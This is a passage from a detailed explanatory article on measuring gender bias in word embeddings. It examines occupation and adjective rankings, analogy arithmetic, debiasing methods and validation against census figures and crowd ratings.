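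Garg and colleagues excluded "smith" from their regressions because it is a common surname, and "conductor" because it can refer to a train or an orchestra, but they kept both words as candidates for the rankings. "Mason" has at least as many meanings, since it can be a stoneworker, a Freemason, a surname or a first name. The names are probably not the main cause of its position, because they are normally capitalized and so have a separate entry, and Chan's rerun with the lower-case entry still put "mason" level with "carpenter". Freemasonry could still be the main cause, since its lodges have traditionally admitted only men.

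Any explanation for the remaining words in that row is a guess. "Designer" may lean female because it often describes handbags and dresses. "Broadcaster" can mean a company as well as a person, which makes its place at the male end harder to interpret.

**Some of the listed words are not occupations.** "Retired" is fifth on the male list by Garg and colleagues, and "student" is eighth on the female list. Both were presumably included because the census also records the status of people without a job. Garg and colleagues also put "student" on a shorter, hand-coded list of professional occupations. "Retired" may lean male because newspapers use it to describe generals, judges and athletes. Bolukbasi and colleagues also had non-occupations among their candidates. The 319 words that Sosnick prints include "acquaintance", "alter ego", "drug addict", "prisoner" and "teenager". "Socialite" and "warrior"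 are the words of this sort that scored high enough to appear on the published lists.

"Weaver" has no obvious reason to be on its list. It is in last place, where a tiny difference in score can decide which word appears, so its inclusion may not need an explanation.

### Sorting the adjectives

The adjectives are harder to sort, because there is no workforce to compare them with.

| Kind of entry | Female end | Male end |
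|---|---|---|
| Gendered by meaning | maternal | boyish |
| Familiar stereotypes | romantic, submissive, hysterical, elegant, caring, delicate, neurotic, attractive | arrogant, heroic |
| Another common sense or use | | honorable |
| No evident explanation | superficial | ascetic, amiable, dissolute, erratic, fanatical, aimless |

Bolukbasi and colleagues consider "maternal" gendered by definition, so finding it at the top of the female list is about as informative as finding "mother" there. The words missing from the male top ten are more interesting. The list includes "aimless" but not "masculine", "manly" or "paternal", which were all candidates.

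Words about a gender don't necessarily lean toward that gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that "male" scores on the female side, though less strongly than "female", and speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the reason. Garg and colleagues have a similar result for older text. They ranked the same adjectives in nine embeddings, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990, which other researchers had trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. In the 1980 embedding, "masculine" is the third most female adjective. Researchers therefore have to screen out gendered words by their meaning before scoring, because the scores don't reliably identify them.

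Half of the adjectives look like stereotypes, but there is little evidence that they are. Garg and colleagues had survey ratings for only three of the 20 words in the published top tens: "submissive", "attractive" and "arrogant". For the other 17, readers have to judge whether the word matches a stereotype, which is usually easy. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for instance, gave crowd workers "caring" as an example of a stereotypically female word. The workers didn't come up with that example, so it is only evidence of what the researchers thought.

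"Hysterical" is ambiguous because it can also mean very funny. In the search for pairs that differ like "she" and "he", the program matched "hysterical" with "comical". Only two of ten crowd workers thought this pair reflected a stereotype. Part of the word's female score may therefore come from articles about comedy rather than descriptions of women as overwrought. The pairing is weak evidence for this, since the program looks for words of similar meaning and "comical" may have been the best available match for a vector that combines both senses.

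"Honorable" could be at the male end because of the American title "the Honorable", which judges and members of Congress use, but the title is capitalized and so again has a separate entry. The lower-case uses "honorable mention" in school sports results and "honorable discharge" from the army could have the same effect. These explanations are conjecture, but the male lean itself looks solid, because "honorable" is among the three most male adjectives in all nine historical embeddings.

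None of the other nine male adjectives appears in the male top ten for any decade either, although the anchor words, formula and candidate list were the same. "Amiable", the third most male adjective in the Google News embedding, was the fourth most *female* adjective in 1920. From the female list, however, "maternal", "hysterical", "caring", "delicate" and "attractive" each appear in the female top ten for at least one decade.

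The historical embeddings were trained with skip-gram on books rather than newspapers, so a word's absence from the older lists doesn't show that its place on the Google News list is a fluke. "Ascetic" may well lean male because of articles about monks. Words as rare as "ascetic" and "dissolute" also probably have less reliable vectors than common ones. A conclusion about men drawn from "aimless" or "dissolute" would rest on a single embedding, with no good explanation of why the word is on the list.

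The historical lists are also a useful check on the occupations. "Nurse" is the most female occupation in all nine decades, "housekeeper" is always in the female top ten, and "architect" is always in the male top ten. "Carpenter" and "mechanic", the two most male occupations in the Google News list, never appear in the historical male top ten. "Mechanic" appears once in the female top ten, in tenth place in 1920.

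### What the candidate list decides

"Homemaker" and "philosopher" are missing from the lists by Garg and colleagues because their study didn't score those words. It scored four words from the list by Bolukbasi and colleagues, and all four reached its top tens: "nurse", "librarian" and "housekeeper" for women and "architect" for men. The three words for women appear in the same order in both studies. This agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent evidence about language because both studies used the same vectors.

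In the other direction, nine of the twenty occupations printed by Garg and colleagues are missing from the 319 words in Sosnick's copy of the other list: "mason", "blacksmith", "retired", "engineer", "shoemaker", "midwife", "cashier", "designer" and "weaver". Nobody seems to have scored "engineer", so its absence from the famous list doesn't show whether the embedding treats engineering as especially male.

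The list of occupations also varied. An earlier workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), describes a list of 215 profession names that excludes words such as "waitress" and "waiter", but its figure caption refers to 249. The later paper has 327. As the list grows, the top twelve words become a smaller and more extreme fraction of it, and colourful words such as "maestro" and "warrior" are more likely to be among them.

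The choice of candidate words doesn't explain every difference between the lists, though. Both studies included "carpenter", "mechanic" and "architect" as candidates. Garg and colleagues rank "carpenter" and "mechanic" as more male than "architect", but Bolukbasi and colleagues rank "architect" sixth and place neither of the other two in the top twelve. Other candidates cannot affect the order of two words, and the choice of formula hardly does, so the different anchor words are the most likely cause.

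For adjectives, the effect of the candidate list is large enough to change the impression that the ranking gives. The catalogue of personality traits that supplied most of the candidates for Garg and colleagues is by Patrick Gunkel and dates from 1987. Sosnick used 590 words from what is evidently the same catalogue, and the same Google News vectors. He added up the vectors of the ten female anchor words used by Bolukbasi and colleagues, subtracted the ten male ones and looked for the traits closest to the result. The top tens were:

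| | Most extreme adjectives, in order |
|---|---|
| Women | vivacious, sexy, prim, maternal, sensual, glamorous, romantic, cute, submissive, libidinous |
| Men | irascible, phlegmatic, loquacious, stolid, charismatic, ascetic, cerebral, pugnacious, honorable, miserly |

Only five of these twenty words are also in the top tens by Garg and colleagues: "maternal", "romantic", "submissive", "ascetic" and "honorable". The main reason is that thirteen of the twenty, including "sexy", "cute", "glamorous" and "irascible", were not on Garg and colleagues' candidate list. They don't explain why. Perhaps they dropped words that were too rare in the historical text, as they did with the adjectives from the surveys.

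Sosnick concludes that the adjectives closest to women are romantic, sexual and about appearance. A reader who saw only the list by Garg and colleagues, which includes "hysterical", "neurotic" and "submissive", could just as easily conclude that news text portrays women as emotionally unstable. Both conclusions come from the same vectors and largely from the same catalogue.

As with the occupations, differences between the candidate lists can't explain all of the disagreement. "Sensual" and "attractive" were candidates in both studies. Of the two, only "sensual" is in Sosnick's top ten, and only "attractive" is in Garg and colleagues' top ten. The anchor words differ here too.

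The catalogue also affects how flattering the lists are. By Sosnick's count, 46% of the traits are negative, 36% are positive and 18% are neutral, so ten words drawn at random would include four or five negative ones. The male list by Garg and colleagues has about five ("dissolute", "arrogant", "erratic", "fanatical" and "aimless") and the female list about four ("submissive", "hysterical", "superficial" and "neurotic"). The number of negative words in each list is therefore roughly what one would expect if it were unrelated to gender, although which negative words appear in each may still be informative.

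The labels on the two ends of a published list may be swapped, which is worth checking before interpreting the list. Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked occupations between "whites" and "minorities". They report "parliamentarian", "advocate", "deputy", "chancellor", "legislator" and "lawyer" as closest to "whites", and "butler", "footballer", "socialite" and "crooner" as closest to "minorities". Sosnick used the same two anchor words and the same vectors, but found the same six words in the same order at the "minorities" end and the other four at the "whites" end. A label swap in one of the two papers is a much more likely explanation than Sosnick's, which is that the contrast comes from how people write about race, with phrases such as "black congressman" probably more common than "white congressman". Such a pattern can't make the same calculation on the same vectors give opposite results.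 Scoring the anchor words themselves would have revealed the mistake, since "whites" has to come out at the "whites" end.

### The warning about single ranks

Garg and colleagues warn in a footnote that "dwelling on individual word rankings in isolation is potentially problematic" because word embeddings are noisy. Their example is that, in the Google News embedding, "hysterical" is more strongly associated with women than "emotional" is. In the appendix they add that readers should look at the historical tables as a whole rather than at individual associations.

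The footnote belongs to a claim about the historical embeddings, in which "hysterical" fell from the fifth most female adjective in 1920 to outside the top 100 by 1990, while "emotional" rose to sixth. Garg and colleagues connect this change with the history of the two words. "Hysterical" was once a catch-all diagnosis for women and later became a general term, while "emotional" became a common way to belittle women. "Emotional" should then rank well above "hysterical" in the Google News embedding, which Google released in the 2010s. Instead, "hysterical" is fourth and "emotional" is not in the top ten.

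The contradiction could come from the difference between books and news, from the sense of "hysterical" that means funny, or from noise. Garg and colleagues don't try to decide which, and they say they focus on large shifts between embeddings for this reason. Yet they use "hysterical" and "emotional" as their main examples of how individual words changed, and they return to the pair in their discussion. This is defensible, because a fall from fifth place to below 100th is a large shift. But the account rests on only two words, and the one embedding of recent news that they checked does not support it.

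## Why nearest-neighbour lists and analogies give different answers

Besides ranking occupations and adjectives, researchers can look for gender in the Google News embedding by listing the words nearest to "she" or by having a program complete analogies such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" All three methods use the same vectors, but each sorts words by a different quantity, so the results can disagree.

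### The neighbours of "she"

To list the nearest neighbours of "she", a program computes its cosine with every other entry in the embedding and prints the entries with the highest values. Any kind of shared context raises a cosine, and gender is only one kind. "She" and "he" are both singular pronouns for a person, and their cosine is 0.61, far above the average of 0.13 that Zhang and colleagues found for random pairs of words. "Woman" and "man" are closer still, at 0.77, and each is the other's nearest neighbour.

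A little algebra separates gender from the rest. For a word $w$ and the vectors $s$ of "she" and $h$ of "he", all of length 1,

$$w\cdot s=\frac{w\cdot s+w\cdot h}{2}+\frac{w\cdot s-w\cdot h}{2}$$

The first fraction is the word's average closeness to both pronouns. The second is half the cosine difference, which is the gender score. A ranking sorts words by the second fraction alone, while a neighbour list sorts them by the sum of both fractions. In a neighbour list based on Chan's figures, "doctor" would therefore come before "librarian", although only "librarian" leans female.

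Bolukbasi and colleagues make the same point about "nurse" and "woman". The two vectors are close partly because nurses and women are both people, and "nurse" is also fairly close to "man". In their view, only the difference between the two distances suggests bias.

Spelling variants, which have separate entries in the table, may take up further places in the list.

### The arithmetic behind "homemaker"

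To complete "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program takes the vector of "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and looks for the word nearest to the result, which is "queen". With vectors of length 1, this is the same as finding the word $d$ with the highest value of

$$\cos(d,b)+\big[\cos(d,\text{woman})-\cos(d,\text{man})\big]$$

where $b$ is the word in the question, here "king". The part in brackets is a gender score with "woman" and "man" as the anchor pair. The program is therefore looking for a word that is similar to $b$ and also leans female. If $b$ is "computer programmer", the answer is "homemaker".

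The first term usually matters much more, because similarity to $b$ ranges from around 0.13 for a random word to 1 for $b$ itself, while gender scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.05 among frequent words.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why the arithmetic works for "king". In its model, each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine, and each attribute independently affects which words occur nearby. The probability that two words occur together is then a product of one factor per attribute. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a word's vector is the sum of contributions from its attributes. "King" and "queen" differ in one attribute, and the arithmetic changes only that one.

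English has no word that means "female computer programmer", so on this theory the arithmetic leads to a point where there is no word, and the program has to return a nearby word instead.

### Letting the program choose both words

Anyone who asks about computer programmers has already chosen an occupation that they suspect of a male lean. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a more systematic search, so they wrote a program that starts from "she" and "he" alone and finds pairs of words $x$ and $y$ that differ in the same way. It scores each pair by

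$$S(x,y)=\begin{cases}\cos(s-h,\;x-y) & \text{if } \|x-y\|\le 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For vectors of length 1, a distance of at most 1 means a cosine of at least 0.5, or an angle of at most 60 degrees. Without this limit, the best partner for nearly every word would be "her", because "her" is so much more female than most words. But the plain arithmetic tends to return near-synonyms. When Bolukbasi and colleagues used it to generate pairs, the results included "petite–diminutive", "east–west" and "seventh inning–eighth inning". Their own formula gave "petite–lanky", "volleyball–football" and "interior designer–architect".

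Ten crowd workers in the United States judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs, saying whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. They rated 72 pairs as gender-appropriate, such as "queen–king" and "waitress–waiter", and 29 as stereotyped, such as "sewing–carpentry" and "nurse–surgeon". The rest include pairs that make no obvious sense as analogies, such as "practicality–durability".

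The paper describes the 29 as pairs that five or more workers called stereotyped. But its table of votes has 38 such pairs, and 29 with six or more votes, so the published figure seems to include only pairs with a strict majority.

The instructions may have influenced some votes. They included "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype, and three of the pairs with the most votes are close to it: "midwife–doctor" (all ten workers), "registered nurse–physician" (nine) and "nurse–surgeon" (nine). The example can't explain the votes for "sewing–carpentry" or "softball–baseball", which each got at least eight.

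"Homemaker–computer programmer" is not among the 150 pairs because the search covered only the 50,000 most frequent entries, and "computer programmer" is number 57,255 (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019, *Fair is Better than Sensational*). The analogy in the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* came from plain vector arithmetic, so the crowd workers' ratings of the 150 pairs don't cover it.

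### The rule against repeating a word

The usual analogy programs never return a word from the question. If someone asks "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the program cannot answer "doctor", although that is arguably the unbiased answer. Nissim and colleagues changed the code to allow it and repeated three well-known questions on the Google News embedding:

| Question | Usual code | Input words allowed |
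|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

They conclude that it isn't fair to call an embedding biased for failing to return a word that the code rules out.

The rule against returning input words comes from the standard analogy test devised by Mikolov and colleagues, which expects four different words in every item. Without the rule, accuracy on that test falls from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program gives answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, also found that the arithmetic tends to return an input word. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and web text, it returned the third word of the question in 93% of cases when input words were allowed.

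The answer "doctor" is not evidence of fairness either, because even an extremely stereotyped embedding could give it. A word has a cosine of 1 with itself, and no other word comes near that. Zhang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.50 between "homemaker" and "computer programmer". To rank above "computer programmer", "homemaker" would need a gender score at least 0.50 higher, which is more than nine standard deviations.

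The pair formula of Bolukbasi and colleagues has the same limitation for a different reason. A word minus itself is zero, so a word paired with itself scores 0. The formula therefore still returns "he is to doctor as she is to nurse" when Nissim and colleagues lift the rule against returning an input word, but "doctor" had no real chance of being chosen.

An analogy's answer also depends on the settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the pair formula with its original settings returns "midwife". Lowering the distance limit from 1 to 0.9 changes the answer to "nurse", and lowering it to 0.8 changes it to "doctors". If the limit stays at 1 but the vocabulary grows from 50,000 to 100,000 entries, the answer is "gynecologist". No list of correct answers exists for checking which settings are right.

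Some of these answers may reflect the patient's gender rather than the doctor's. Gynecologists, obstetricians and midwives, who all have female patients, are in the top ten for this question under the plain arithmetic. Replacing "woman" with "dog" gives "veterinarian", where "dog" describes the patient.

People also choose which questions to ask and which answers to print. Nissim and colleagues describe a case from a paper on racial bias by Manzini and colleagues, which reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the question backwards, and the program had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had looked through several of the top answers and, despite the mistake, found one that seemed to confirm the bias they expected.

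### Is "homemaker" just a similar word?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" has nothing to do with gender. If "man" and "woman" had identical vectors, subtracting one and adding the other would change nothing, and the program would return the term most similar to "computer programmer". The more similar the two vectors are, the closer the real calculation comes to this. The cosine similarity of "man" and "woman" is 0.77. For "homemaker" and "computer programmer" it is 0.50, which is also much higher than for random words. Zhang and colleagues attribute this similarity to noise, since the two terms have no obvious connection and neither is common.

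One test of this argument used 550 pairs of words from the standard analogy test that are unrelated to gender, such as "apple" and "apples". The two words in a pair had an average cosine of 0.62. The first word of each pair replaced $x$ in the question "man is to $x$ as woman is to what?", to which the second word is a senseless answer. The program still returned the second word for 22% of all pairs and for 76% of the plurals.

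This shows that an answer to a man–woman question needn't have anything to do with gender, though gender may still have played a part in "homemaker". The argument is strictly true only as the two vectors become identical, and their cosine is only 0.77. The difference between "woman" and "man" has a length of $\sqrt{2-2\times0.77}\approx0.68$, which is large compared with the word vectors' length of 1. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that such differences are generally long. The starting word remains the nearest to the result because adding the difference moves away from every word in the vocabulary.

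It would help to check which word is closest to the third word of the analogy when the first two are left out, as Linzen recommends for analogies in general. In Linzen's vectors, this alone solved 70% of the plural analogies. Zhang and colleagues don't report the nearest neighbour of "computer programmer". It is unlikely to be "homemaker", because "programmer" and the names of other technical jobs presumably have cosines above the 0.50 of "homemaker". In the analogy, a word with a cosine of 0.60 and a gender score of zero would rank above "homemaker" unless the gender score of "homemaker" were above 0.10. Since "homemaker" is the most female of the 327 occupations on the she–he scale, its gender score is probably why the analogy returns it.

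My best reading of the numbers would be too strong if it left out similarity, which "homemaker" needed to be in contention at all.

 Both parts of the formula contributed, and the analogy adds nothing about gender that the two words' scores don't already give directly.

The pair formula uses similarity only to decide which pairs are eligible, then ranks them by how well their difference lines up with "she" minus "he". Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate their criticism when they say that the formula simply returns pairs of similar words. They also describe it as requiring a distance of exactly 1, when it allows any distance up to 1. If similarity alone determined the results, the 150 pairs would be full of plurals and synonyms, but the crowd workers found nearly half of them gender-appropriate.

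### The gender direction without the analogies

Neither objection affects the rankings. A ranking scores every candidate, so there is no input word to exclude and no search for the nearest word. The similarity of "she" and "he" doesn't affect them either, because subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share.

A ranking does need the difference between female and male words to point in a reasonably consistent direction. Fournier and colleagues tested this kind of consistency on the Google News vectors, using forty relations with up to fifty pairs each. The average cosine between the differences was 0.30 for inflections, such as singular and plural, and 0.20 for encyclopedic relations, such as country and capital. Much of the second figure doesn't depend on correct pairing, since the average was still 0.17 when they matched words at random within each relation, so that France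 might go with Beijing. Countries and capitals lie in separate regions of the space, so the difference between any country and any capital points in roughly the same direction.

The difference vectors of the ten gender pairs have an average cosine of 0.5, so they are more consistent than either group. Some of that consistency may also come from the words lying in two separate regions, but this wouldn't matter for a gender scale, which only needs the female anchor words to lie on one side and the male ones on the other. The average female vector minus the average male vector is the same however one pairs the words.

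### Gendered neighbours after the score is zero

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the gender direction to remove bias. For each word that isn't gendered by definition, their method subtracts the component along the gender direction and rescales the vector to length 1. It then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both. After these changes, the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 analogies fell from 19% to 6%, and the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician".

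In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined the neighbours instead. They took the altered embedding, excluded words that are gendered by definition, and measured each remaining word's original gender lean by its score in the original embedding. In one test, they grouped the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words into two clusters without using the gender labels. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. They also counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated this count with the word's original score.

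| Test | Original embedding | After bias removal |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier's accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original score, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| Correlation of neighbours with original score, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

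The reason is largely geometric. If two words have gender scores $p$ and $q$ and a cosine of $c$, removing the gender direction changes the cosine to

$$\frac{c-pq}{\sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-q^2)}}$$

Occupations have an average absolute score of about 0.08 on the gender direction. If two female-leaning occupations had that score and a cosine of 0.50, removing the gender direction would lower their cosine to 0.497. If they each scored 0.30, it would fall only to 0.45. Almost all of the similarity between words lies in the other 299 dimensions, so most words keep their neighbours.

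Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, removing the differences between chosen word pairs makes a word neutral with respect to those pairs, but the proof doesn't cover other pairs. "Policewoman" minus "policeman" may point in a different direction from "woman" minus "man", so a word that is neutral on the second scale can still be gendered on the first. Using a few pairs therefore can't remove every gender association, which they suggest may be why the words still cluster. The proof also requires removing every direction that the pairs' differences span, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues removed only the first principal component.

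How much of the remaining pattern should be called "bias" is debatable. Gonen and Goldberg's most female words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones include "rookie" and "training camp". Words about sport should stay close to each other after any change to their gender scores. They didn't repeat the tests with a direction unrelated to gender, which would have shown how much of the 92.5% comes from words on the same topic staying together.

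The distinction doesn't matter for some uses. Gonen and Goldberg call analogies "party tricks" and worry more about a program that screens résumés. If it learned from past decisions that favoured men, it could learn to favour words that men tend to use, even if none of those words was close to "he" in the embedding.

Later methods try to remove more of the gender bias. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes one that trains a classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats the process. Another, RAN-Debias, targets bias in a word's nearest neighbours, called "proximity bias". *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) reports that RAN-Debias reduced this bias by at least 42% in vectors from GloVe, a different embedding program.

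Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour count can also serve as a gender score. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, it is

$$\frac{F-M}{100}$$

where $F$ and $M$ are the numbers of female-leaning and male-leaning words among the 100 nearest neighbours in a list of gender-neutral words. A word with 70 female-leaning and 30 male-leaning neighbours scores 0.40. The count is not independent of the gender direction, because the cosine difference decides which way each neighbour leans. It also ignores how strongly they lean, so a neighbour with a score of 0.001 counts as much as "homemaker".

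With "she" and "he" as anchor words, Zhang and colleagues compared the neighbour count with the cosine difference on which way 320 professions lean. The agreement was 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance. An occupation can lean slightly male by its cosine difference while most of its neighbours lean female, because the cosine difference compares the word with the pronouns and the neighbour count depends on which way the nearest supposedly neutral words lean.

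## Checking the rankings against the workforce and people's judgments

Any set of scores can be ranked, even if the scores measure nothing outside the embedding. To find out what they measure, researchers compare them with outside data, such as the share of women in each job or people's ratings of the words. They take every word that has both a score and an outside figure and check how well one predicts the other. A good match with census figures suggests that the scores reflect who does the job, while a good match with ratings suggests that they reflect what people believe about it.

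Most of these comparisons are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman's correlation uses only how the words rank on each measure. Researchers who fit a line often report $r^2$ instead, the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for.

Garg and colleagues report an $r^2$ of 0.499 between occupation scores and women's share of the jobs, which is an $r$ of about 0.71. Even specialists confuse the two measures. Durrheim and colleagues repeat the result as "r = .50". *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) cites correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity from Garg and colleagues. These also appear to be $r^2$ values (0.655 and 0.146), so the correlations would be about 0.81 and 0.38.

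### Crowd ratings and a second embedding

Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten crowd workers in the United States whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, which gave each one a whole-number rating from 0 to 10. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and the she–he scores was 0.51. One ranking therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other, although they call the correlation strong.

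Some of the disagreement must come from the ratings, because ten votes are a crude measure. If a second group of ten workers produced ratings that correlated at 0.80 with the first group's, noise in the ratings would have lowered the correlation between the rankings and the ratings from 0.57 to 0.51. The 0.80 is invented, but the real figure would have to be very low for noise in the ratings to explain most of the disagreement.

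They also scored the same occupations in an embedding trained on web pages with another program, GloVe. The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81, so the ranking isn't just a quirk of word2vec or of news text. This is evidence that the scores are reliable, meaning that they stay similar when the corpus and program change, but not that they are valid, meaning that they capture what researchers say they capture. For example, "maestro" has a masculine ending in both corpora, so both embeddings could place it at the male end for a reason that has little to do with stereotypes.

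### Women's share of each job

Garg and colleagues used 2015 US census data for the workforce comparison. Their regression for the Google News embedding covers 66 occupations and leaves out "midwife", which had no 2015 figure. The table gives their results for several embeddings.

| Embedding and occupations | $r^2$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Google News, all occupations (journal version) | 0.499 | 0.71 |
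| Google News, all occupations (preprint) | 0.462 | 0.68 |
| Google News, professional occupations (preprint) | 0.548 | 0.74 |
| Nine historical book embeddings (preprint) | 0.107 to 0.301 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| GloVe, Common Crawl web pages (preprint) | 0.127 | 0.36 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire (preprint) | 0.085 | 0.29 |

The two versions of the study measure women's share differently, which may be why the first two figures differ. The journal version uses percentages, while the preprint uses the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the proportion of women. Log odds stretch the ends of the scale, so the step from 90% to 99% women is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%.

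Google News gives by far the best fit in the table. Garg and colleagues present the two GloVe results as further validation, and both are statistically significant, but workforce share accounts for only about an eighth of the variance in one and a twelfth in the other. These weak results are hard to reconcile with the 0.81 agreement between Google News and web-trained GloVe. If the GloVe scores were related to the workforce only through what they share with the Google News scores, their correlation with women's share would be about 0.81 × 0.68, or 0.55, but the reported value is 0.36. The two studies used different occupations and anchor words, and perhaps different GloVe vectors, so both results may be correct. Still, the Google News figure can't be assumed to be typical of word embeddings in general.

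*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found a correlation of 0.57 between embedding scores for 62 single-word occupations and official UK statistics on men and women in those jobs. Across the occupations, closeness to the female words and closeness to the male words correlated at 0.70, which again shows why a gender score has to be the difference between the two.

The census figures are imperfect too. They use a scheme that applies 1950 occupational categories to every later census, and these categories don't always match single words. The category for chemists, for instance, counts towards both "chemist" and "scientist". The articles in the Google News corpus also predate 2015 and aren't necessarily about American workers. These mismatches probably lower the correlation, so 0.71 may understate how well the scores track the jobs that journalists were writing about.

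A high correlation still doesn't show that a score of zero means equal numbers of women and men, because a correlation doesn't depend on where zero lies. Garg and colleagues checked this separately, and in the journal version the fitted score for a job split 50–50 is between −0.021 and −0.002, which is slightly male but close to neutral. That result applies only to this embedding and this formula. In the preprint's regression, a score of −0.05 in the Google News embedding corresponds to a workforce that is about 26% women. Garg and colleagues report that the same score corresponds to about 12% in the historical embeddings.

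### Do the scores follow jobs or stereotypes?

Women's share of a job and people's stereotypes about it are closely related, so a correlation with one could be due to the other. Garg and colleagues tried to separate them using the crowd ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected. They list 44 of their occupations as having ratings. In the preprint, the ratings alone account for 66% of the variance in the Google News scores, and workforce share alone accounts for 41%.

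The 66% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, much higher than the 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with ratings from the same source. This is probably partly because the shorter list consists of common one-word jobs such as "nurse" and "carpenter", without entries like "socialite", "maestro" and "alter ego". The twenty anchor words may also have raised the correlation, as may the use of Pearson's correlation, which gives more weight than Spearman's to a few extreme words.

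Garg and colleagues then entered both predictors into one regression. The ratings still predicted the scores ($p<10^{-5}$), but workforce share no longer did ($p>0.2$). They conclude that the embedding matches human stereotypes more closely than it matches actual employment.

In another test, they used workforce share to predict the embedding scores and, separately, the crowd's ratings, then subtracted each prediction from the actual value to get a residual. If "nurse" scores more female than its workforce share predicts, it has a female residual. The two sets of residuals correlated at 0.65 in the preprint, so occupations that the crowd considers more female than their workforce share predicts also tend to score that way in the embedding.

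The journal version gives a residual correlation of 0.811 and doesn't mention the joint regression in its main text. The change is bigger than it looks. If $R^2$ is the fit with both predictors and $r_w^2$ is the fit with workforce share alone, the residual correlation $q$ satisfies

$$q^2=\frac{R^2-r_w^2}{1-r_w^2}$$

as long as all the regressions use the same occupations. In the preprint, suppose workforce share adds nothing to the ratings, so that $R^2$ stays at 0.66. Then $q^2$ is (0.66 − 0.41)/0.59, or 0.42, and $q$ is 0.65, exactly as reported. The preprint is therefore consistent with itself.

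In the journal version, the ratings alone have an $r^2$ of 0.655 and workforce share alone has 0.452. A residual correlation of 0.811 would require a joint $R^2$ of about 0.81, so adding workforce share to the ratings would greatly improve the fit, which is the opposite of what the preprint found. One of the published numbers may be wrong, since 0.811 is suspiciously close to 0.809, the plain correlation between scores and ratings. The data or the method may also have changed between versions.

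Either way, the crowd ratings predict something that workforce share doesn't. Only the preprint supports the stronger claim that workforce share adds nothing once the ratings are known, and the journal's numbers contradict it. The claim would be fragile anyway, because with about 44 occupations and two closely related predictors, the regression favours the less noisy predictor, and the census figures are noisy. The crowd workers were also judging the same words that journalists use, with the same secondary meanings, while the census counts the people in each occupation.

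### Secretary, sailor and other residuals

Garg and colleagues also list the occupations with the largest residuals, meaning those whose scores differ most from what their workforce share predicts.

| Direction | Occupations |
|---|---|
| More male than predicted | secretary, mechanic, musician, architect, janitor, carpenter, broker, geologist, accountant, economist |
| More female than predicted | nurse, housekeeper, gardener, clerk, librarian, sailor, judge, artist, dancer, painter |

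"Secretary" is first on the male side, although well over nine in ten secretaries in the United States are women. Its rank means that the word leans less female than such a workforce would predict, not that it leans male. No familiar stereotype explains this, because people think of secretaries as women. The likely reason is that the news also uses "secretary" for political posts, such as foreign secretary, defense secretary and party secretary, and most of the people in those posts have been men.

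This explanation also fits Garg and colleagues' ranking of occupations by closeness to Asian surnames, in which "secretary" came third, after "professor" and "official". That placement could come from reports about party secretaries in China, but not from office work in America. Garg and colleagues excluded "conductor" from the regressions because it has two meanings, and they should have excluded "secretary" for the same reason.

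On the female side, "sailor", "gardener" and "judge" don't match a stereotype of women's work either. The log odds may partly explain why "sailor" is there. They are very low for a job with almost no women, so the regression predicts an extremely male score. If the job's actual score is only moderately male, it counts as more female than predicted.

Seven of the twenty words, including "nurse" and "carpenter", are also in the ranking's top tens. Some overlap is expected because when a predictor accounts for 46% of the variance in the scores, the residuals have a correlation of $\sqrt{1-0.46}\approx0.73$ with the scores. A word with an extreme score will therefore often have a large residual, even if the cause is random error. A large residual is a good reason to look up how newspapers use a word, but it doesn't measure the stereotype about the job.

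### Adjectives and animal names

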